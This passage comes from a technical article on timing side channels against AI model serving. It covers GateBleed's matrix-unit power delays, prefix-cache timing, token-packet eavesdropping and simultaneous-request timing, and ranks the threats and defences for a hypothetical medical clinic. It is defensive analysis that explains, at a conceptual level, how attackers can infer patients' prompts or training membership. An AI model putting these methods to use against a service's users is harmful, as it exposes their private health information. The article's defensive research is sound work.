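Kalyanapu and colleagues also include differentially private training among the defences that fail, but they did not test it, and their argument does not apply to it. Such training adds noise while the model learns, so that no single record has much influence on the finished weights. The privacy guarantee covers everything the model computes from those weights, including a decision to stop early, so observing that decision through the hardware does not bypass it. The protection may be weak if the noise is small, and more noise usually makes the model less accurate.

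Monitoring software is unlikely to catch the attack either. Three research systems for detecting hardware attacks recognised most of the other attacks in the same test, but they detected GateBleed at most 10% of the time, even after retraining.

### Changing how the unit saves power

The remaining defences stop the unit's power level from depending on what the victim did. The simplest is to hold the unit permanently at one level, so that every program always waits equally long. Another is to reset the unit whenever the core switches from one program to another. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the costs:

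| Defence | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Unit always fully on | Up to 12% | None reported |
| Unit held at the first power-saving level | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Unit held at the second power-saving level | 5% | 11.1% |
| Unit always at the deepest level | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, fewer than 10 switches a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset at each switch, about 1,000 switches a second | 11.6% | 30% |

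Keeping the unit on should also stop Thor, because Dizani and colleagues could measure the effect of zeros clearly only when the unit had partly powered down. They put the increase in power use at 2.59% to 12.33%. The lower figure matches the difference in whole-processor power that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured between a fully powered unit and one at its deepest power-down level.

Resetting the unit adds little overhead when programs switch rarely, as they would on a server that mostly runs one model. In 2026 Kalyanapu and colleagues recommended it as "affordable and effective", with a 2% to 9% increase in power at typical switching rates. A year earlier, NC State had quoted a member of the same team as saying that interim fixes of this kind were "unacceptable in production AI deployments". The measurements support the 2026 recommendation for servers that rarely switch programs. But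 a reset by the operating system cannot protect an enclave from its host, because it requires trust in whoever runs the machine.

The evidence on these fixes is somewhat inconsistent. According to the text of the 2026 article, keeping the unit fully on closes the leak. But according to a chart caption in the same article, deeper power-saving levels block more of the attacks and use more power, whereas in the 2025 measurements deeper levels used less power. Other researchers would need to repeat the tests before a provider could rely on a particular setting.

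Kalyanapu and colleagues say they reported the problem to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and that Intel confirmed it. In June 2024, Lenovo released new firmware, the built-in software that controls a computer's hardware, for one of its servers. The researchers wrote in their 2025 paper that this update dealt with the most critical forms of the attack, but in their 2026 article they wrote that it removes only the two deepest power-saving levels. This weakens a network version of the attack, but the same-core attacks still work. Dizani and colleagues found that Thor also still worked after the update.

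A provider can protect the clinic's model without changing AMX by running it on cores that no other customer's programs can use. Those cores then sit idle whenever the model isn't running.

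## Weighing access against the fineness of the signal

An attacker closer to a computation should see smaller pieces of it, and so need fewer observations. Kalyanapu and colleagues state this rule for AMX, writing that a program on the victim's core gets "fine-grained observations, implying fewer iterations required for secret leakage". If the rule held for all four positions, the clinic could judge an attacker by distance alone. The table compares the positions using published results.

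| | Remote user | Network eavesdropper | Co-tenant | Same-core attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account with the service | A point on the victim's network path | A program on the same machine | A program on the same core, and permission to query the model |
| What the attacker times | Answers to their own requests | Someone else's encrypted packets, whose sizes they also record | Their own reads from main memory | Their own matrix operations |
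| Fineness of the signal | A stored stretch of a prompt, often in blocks of 16 tokens | A packet holding one token or a few | One whole answer | A few layers of the model during one request |
| Main source of noise | Other customers' requests | Congestion and server load, which blur the gaps between packets but not their sizes | Uneven memory traffic from the serving software | Other programs taking turns on the core |
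| What researchers have shown to leak | Whether someone recently sent a given text | Topic, language and some of the wording of an answer | Length of an answer, and sometimes a refusal | Early exits, choice of expert and, less reliably, training records |
| Defence | Separate caches for each customer | Padding, grouped tokens, or fixed-size packets at a fixed rate | Serving software without steady traffic to main memory, or an unshared machine | A reset of the matrix unit at each program switch, or a reserved core |

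The co-tenant column relies on Song and colleagues' attack through shared main memory, and the same-core column on GateBleed.

The rule fails for the two middle columns. An eavesdropper has no account and no program on any server, yet can single out a packet that holds one token. The co-tenant in Song and colleagues' attack ran a program inside the victim's machine but learned only how long each answer was. The eavesdropper has the advantage because it sees the answer itself, in encrypted pieces, while the co-tenant sees only a by-product of the work. Kalyanapu and colleagues also cite Cache Telepathy, a 2020 attack that timed a processor's memory cache to recover a model's architecture. That could help the provider's competitors, but it reveals nothing about a patient.

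Closer attackers do not always need fewer observations. Sun and Xiao's remote user needed only one attempt to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was cached. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, an eavesdropper could use the same recorded traffic to infer both which model had answered and what kind of prompt the user had sent. The same-core attacker times the matrix unit repeatedly during one query, and more timings would not correct most of the errors on training records.

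### Why the columns have no success rates

The success rates in these papers are not on a common scale. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) reviewed 83 papers on hardware side channels from eight leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They distinguish an attack's spatial resolution, the smallest unit it can tell apart, from its temporal resolution, how quickly the attacker can take successive readings. The fineness row in the table describes spatial resolution. Fifteen of the 79 papers that should have reported spatial resolution did not, and 26 of 82 omitted temporal resolution.

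Of the 52 papers for which fair comparison was relevant, 35 compared their attack unfairly with earlier work, usually by citing raw numbers from different hardware or a different threat model. Some papers counted only bits with the wrong value in their error rate, while others also counted missing or extra bits. Thirty of 81 papers did not test how their attack coped with noise, and another 21 did so only in part.

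Papers on AI systems have the same problem. Sun and Xiao report an advantage of at least 0.98 on a server running at up to half its capacity, while Kalyanapu and colleagues report that GateBleed identifies training records with 81% accuracy. GateBleed's published true-positive rate of 78% and false-positive rate of 16% give it an advantage of 0.62. The two results are then on the same scale, but the higher figure does not make the remote user's attack better, because the attacks infer different things. The remote user tests whether a text is in a server's cache, which directly affects the server's speed, while GateBleed tests whether a record was in the training data, which the model's behaviour reflects only loosely.

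The survey also shows that little research covers the hardware that runs most AI. Of the 83 papers, 73 describe attacks on ordinary processors and nine describe attacks on separate GPUs.

### One hardware effect from three positions

GateBleed is the best single test of the rule because one research group considered the same hardware effect, the delay when AMX wakes after being idle, from three attacker positions. The evidence differs greatly between them.

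The group measured the same-core attack end to end by running a model and an attacking program on one core and comparing the attacker's guesses with the truth. The result for their image model clearly supports the rule, because the model's early exits were detectable on the shared core but not in its response time.

Kalyanapu and colleagues conclude that a remote attack is possible because their early-exit language model answered sooner for sentences from its training data than for new ones, but they report no success rate for such an attack. The difference is also weak evidence about AMX's power saving, because a model that stops after 12 of its 24 layers does about half the work and would answer sooner even if the matrix unit never powered down. The paper cites earlier studies in which researchers inferred early exits and training records from response times alone.

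The argument that an eavesdropper could learn something by timing a service's answers to someone else's requests comes only from reading code. Three of the 20 code patterns that Kalyanapu and colleagues list mention an observer who only measures time, but the paper describes no experiment in which an eavesdropper learned anything about a model or its users. In their 2026 article, Kalyanapu and colleagues narrowed the threat model for AI secrets to an attacker on the same core.

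GateBleed therefore supports half of the rule. Being on the same core gave a finer signal, and without that signal the attacker would have learned nothing from the image model. It is unclear whether being on the same core also reduces the number of observations needed, because there are no counts for the two remote positions.

The right defence also depends on the attacker's position. In the 2026 tests, resetting the matrix unit at each program switch stopped the same-core attacks on models but left a remote leak through the same hardware open. Lenovo's firmware update had roughly the opposite effect. A provider that tests a fix from only one position could wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

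Defences for prefix caches have similar limits. Yan and Zhang state that their system, Mirage, does not address hardware side channels or leaks through the number of tokens. Addagada assumes an attacker who cannot reach GPU memory or the operating system's timers. Both designs could work as intended and still offer no protection against a program on the clinic's server.

### When network noise hides a delay

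Whether a remote attacker can detect a hardware delay depends on the delay's size relative to the noise. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured response times on a working network that carried tens of terabytes a day, with a single direct Ethernet link between attacker and server. The standard deviation was about 30,000 clock cycles. The experiment demonstrated remote reading of a server's memory, not an attack on an AI model.

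They compared AMX with AVX-512, one of Intel's older vector units.

| | AVX-512 | AMX |
|---|---|---|
| Delay when the unit wakes | About 150 cycles | About 20,000 cycles |
| Network noise | About 30,000 cycles | About 30,000 cycles |
| Delay divided by noise | 0.005 | 0.67 |
| Published leak rate | About 0.000001 bits per second | About 0.07 bits per second |

The AVX-512 delay is one two-hundredth of the noise. Even the AMX delay is smaller than the noise, so a single response is weak evidence of whether the unit was awake. Averaging many responses reveals the AMX difference, and the published rate corresponds to one bit every 15 seconds. At the AVX-512 rate, one bit would take more than eleven days.

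The AMX delay is about 133 times as long as the AVX-512 delay, but the leak was about 70,000 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, the gap in speed should be larger than the gap in signal. The exact factor of 70,000 is less reliable. Kalyanapu and colleagues write that the older attack could not reliably leak even one byte on this network, so its reported rate of a millionth of a bit per second may be an estimate.

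The same group simulated extra network noise. The accuracy of the AVX-512 channel collapsed almost at once, while the AMX channel stayed accurate up to the noise level of the real link. That link was one hop, and a customer across the internet is many hops away. Kalyanapu and colleagues include robustness to wide-area network noise in a diagram of the channel's qualities, but the one-hop measurement is not enough to establish this.

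Noise also explains why results from quiet laboratories can mislead. According to the 2025 paper, earlier remote attacks often worked only on networks without other users' traffic. A threat model should therefore name the network on which an attack was measured, since a "remote" attacker could be one switch away or on another continent.

### When a distant attacker has a strong signal

Some delays are so long that network noise hardly matters. In Sun and Xiao's tests on an idle server, a single cache match could save 68 to 69 milliseconds. GateBleed's 20,000 cycles correspond to about ten microseconds, so the noise on its network link was about 15 microseconds, and the time saved by a cache match is roughly 4,500 times as long. The two figures come from different machines, and a long internet route is noisier than one Ethernet link, but the gap is large enough to allow for both differences.

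The noise that matters for this remote user arises inside the server. Abu Bakar and Pennas and colleagues found that other customers' requests there can hide a cache match. Moving the attacker farther away would not have changed either result much.

The server's software also determines how fine a timing signal a remote user can observe. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), which introduced EarlyBird, describes timing differences caused by a single cached token on SGLang. The attacker measured them over a local network and averaged several samples for each token. vLLM matches whole blocks of 16 tokens, which makes the signal coarser for every remote user, however close they are to the server.

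A network eavesdropper observes the victim more directly than a remote user does. The eavesdropper sees each packet of another person's conversation as it happens, and usually knows which device it belongs to. A remote user has more control, but times only their own requests and learns about other people indirectly, from what those people left in the cache.

Attackers can also remove much of the network's noise. In ordinary remote timing, the attacker measures a response time R = t + b + J, where t is the time the server spends on the request, b is the average time in transit and J is random variation. Comparing two response times reliably shows which request took the server longer only if the difference in t is larger than the difference in J. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by having both requests reach the server in one packet,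 so that the variation on the way there is the same for both and cancels out. The attacker then looks only at which reply the server sent first, an order that delays on the way back do not change. The remaining noise comes from variation inside the server.

Over the internet, this method detected a difference of 100 nanoseconds, while conventional timing could detect nothing smaller than ten microseconds, a hundred times as long. Van Goethem and colleagues found the accuracy similar to that of an attack launched on the server, so an attacker using this method does not need to be close to the server to detect small differences. For a given difference, the method also needs fewer measurements than conventional timing, although the 100-nanosecond result still took about 40,000 pairs of requests. Each pair shows only which reply came first, not by how much.

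The method needs a protocol, such as HTTP/2, that can carry several requests over one connection at the same time. Sending two requests over separate HTTP/1.1 connections brought no improvement. The attacker must also send the requests or trick the victim's browser into sending them, so the method does not help someone who only listens. Van Goethem and colleagues tested websites, services on the Tor network and a Wi-Fi login method, not AI services.

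However, attacks on prefix caches already rely on order. PromptPeek used the order in which the attacker's answers came back. Sun and Xiao count the processing steps in which requests finish, and calculate that their measurement tolerates timing errors of up to about 38 milliseconds on an Nvidia L40S. The clinic's provider should therefore not count on the network to hide a shared cache.

### Ranking the clinic's attackers

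The clinic has to decide which attackers to deal with first. Suppose its provider keeps each account's cache separate, as large providers now generally do, but the clinic sends all its patients' questions under one account. Suppose also that patients type their names into a form before they describe their conditions. Then the remote user to worry about is another patient, or somebody pretending to be one.

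In the table, likelihood means how easily someone could reach the position and learn something about a patient. Harm means how much a successful attack would reveal. The ranks are judgements based on the published evidence, and 1 is the highest.

| Position | Likelihood now | Harm now | With a whole machine | With streaming off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | 1 | 2 | Likelihood 1, harm 2 | Likelihood 2, harm 3 |
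| Remote user | 2 | 1 | Likelihood 2, harm 1 | Likelihood 1, harm 1 |
| Co-tenant | 3 | 4 | Ruled out | Likelihood 3, harm 4 |
| Same-core attacker | 4 | 3 | Ruled out | Likelihood 4, harm 2 |

The eavesdropper is the most likely attacker because the clinic's guest Wi-Fi is open to anyone in the waiting room, and the attack needs no account and no mistake by the provider. McDonald and Bar Or report near-perfect topic classification for most of the 28 commercial models they tested. However, several providers have since added padding, and searching for a topic among medical questions would be harder than their test. The eavesdropper may also be able to see who is holding the phone.

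The remote user has to guess a name and a condition, and the server must still have the prompt stored. This attacker ranks first for harm because a correct guess links a condition to a named patient. If the clinic's software took the name from the patient's login, nobody could submit another patient's name, and prompts from different patients would stop matching at the name.

The two hardware attackers are less likely because they need to run a program on the right server. The same-core attacker also needs a turn on the right core, a model that runs on AMX, and a model design that reveals its decisions. A co-tenant who learns only the length of an answer learns little about a patient's health.

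The harm from a same-core attack is harder to judge. The attack shows only that the training data included a record the attacker already has, which matters if inclusion reveals a diagnosis or if the patient had not agreed to the use. A cached prompt disappears within minutes or hours, but a trained model can keep leaking this fact for as long as the provider uses it.

If the clinic rents a whole machine to run the model, no other customer's program can share the server or take turns on its cores. This is an inference from how the attacker positions work, not an experimental result. Renting the machine would not protect the clinic from the machine's owner or from malicious software that the clinic installed itself. It would not stop the eavesdropper either. The remote user would also be unaffected, because the clinic's patients would still share a cache.

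A private machine could make timing attacks easier for the remaining attackers. Other customers' requests are the main noise for a remote user, and a machine that serves one clinic would often have few other requests. The load experiments suggest that cached prompts would then be easier to recognise. An eavesdropper would also see cleaner gaps between an answer's packets, since heavy load reduced what Wei and colleagues could learn from them. But the clinic would control the serving software, so it could separate its patients' caches and pad their answers without waiting for a provider.

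Turning off streaming mainly affects the eavesdropper. The service then sends the whole answer at once, so the eavesdropper can no longer see the lengths of individual tokens or the gaps between them, but still sees the size of the question, the size of the answer and the total delay. This is close to what the co-tenant learns. In Pouryousef and colleagues' tests, the size of the request alone was enough to identify the kind of prompt about half the time. McDonald and Bar Or cite work showing that the number of tokens in an answer can depend on which category a model chose. If the clinic's assistant replies with the name of a condition from a short list, the length of the reply could narrow the list considerably.

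Turning off streaming does not weaken the remote user's attack. Abu Bakar measured the difference between cached and uncached prompts using only unstreamed answers. The remote user therefore moves to first for both likelihood and harm, while the eavesdropper drops to second for likelihood and third for harm. The clinic must also turn off streaming between its server and its patients' phones.

Neither option deals with the remote user, whose attack is probably the least burdensome to prevent. The clinic could ask for a separate cache for each patient, or start every prompt with a patient number that users cannot choose. Either change would lose the time saved by sharing its standard instructions between patients, which matters most if those instructions are long.
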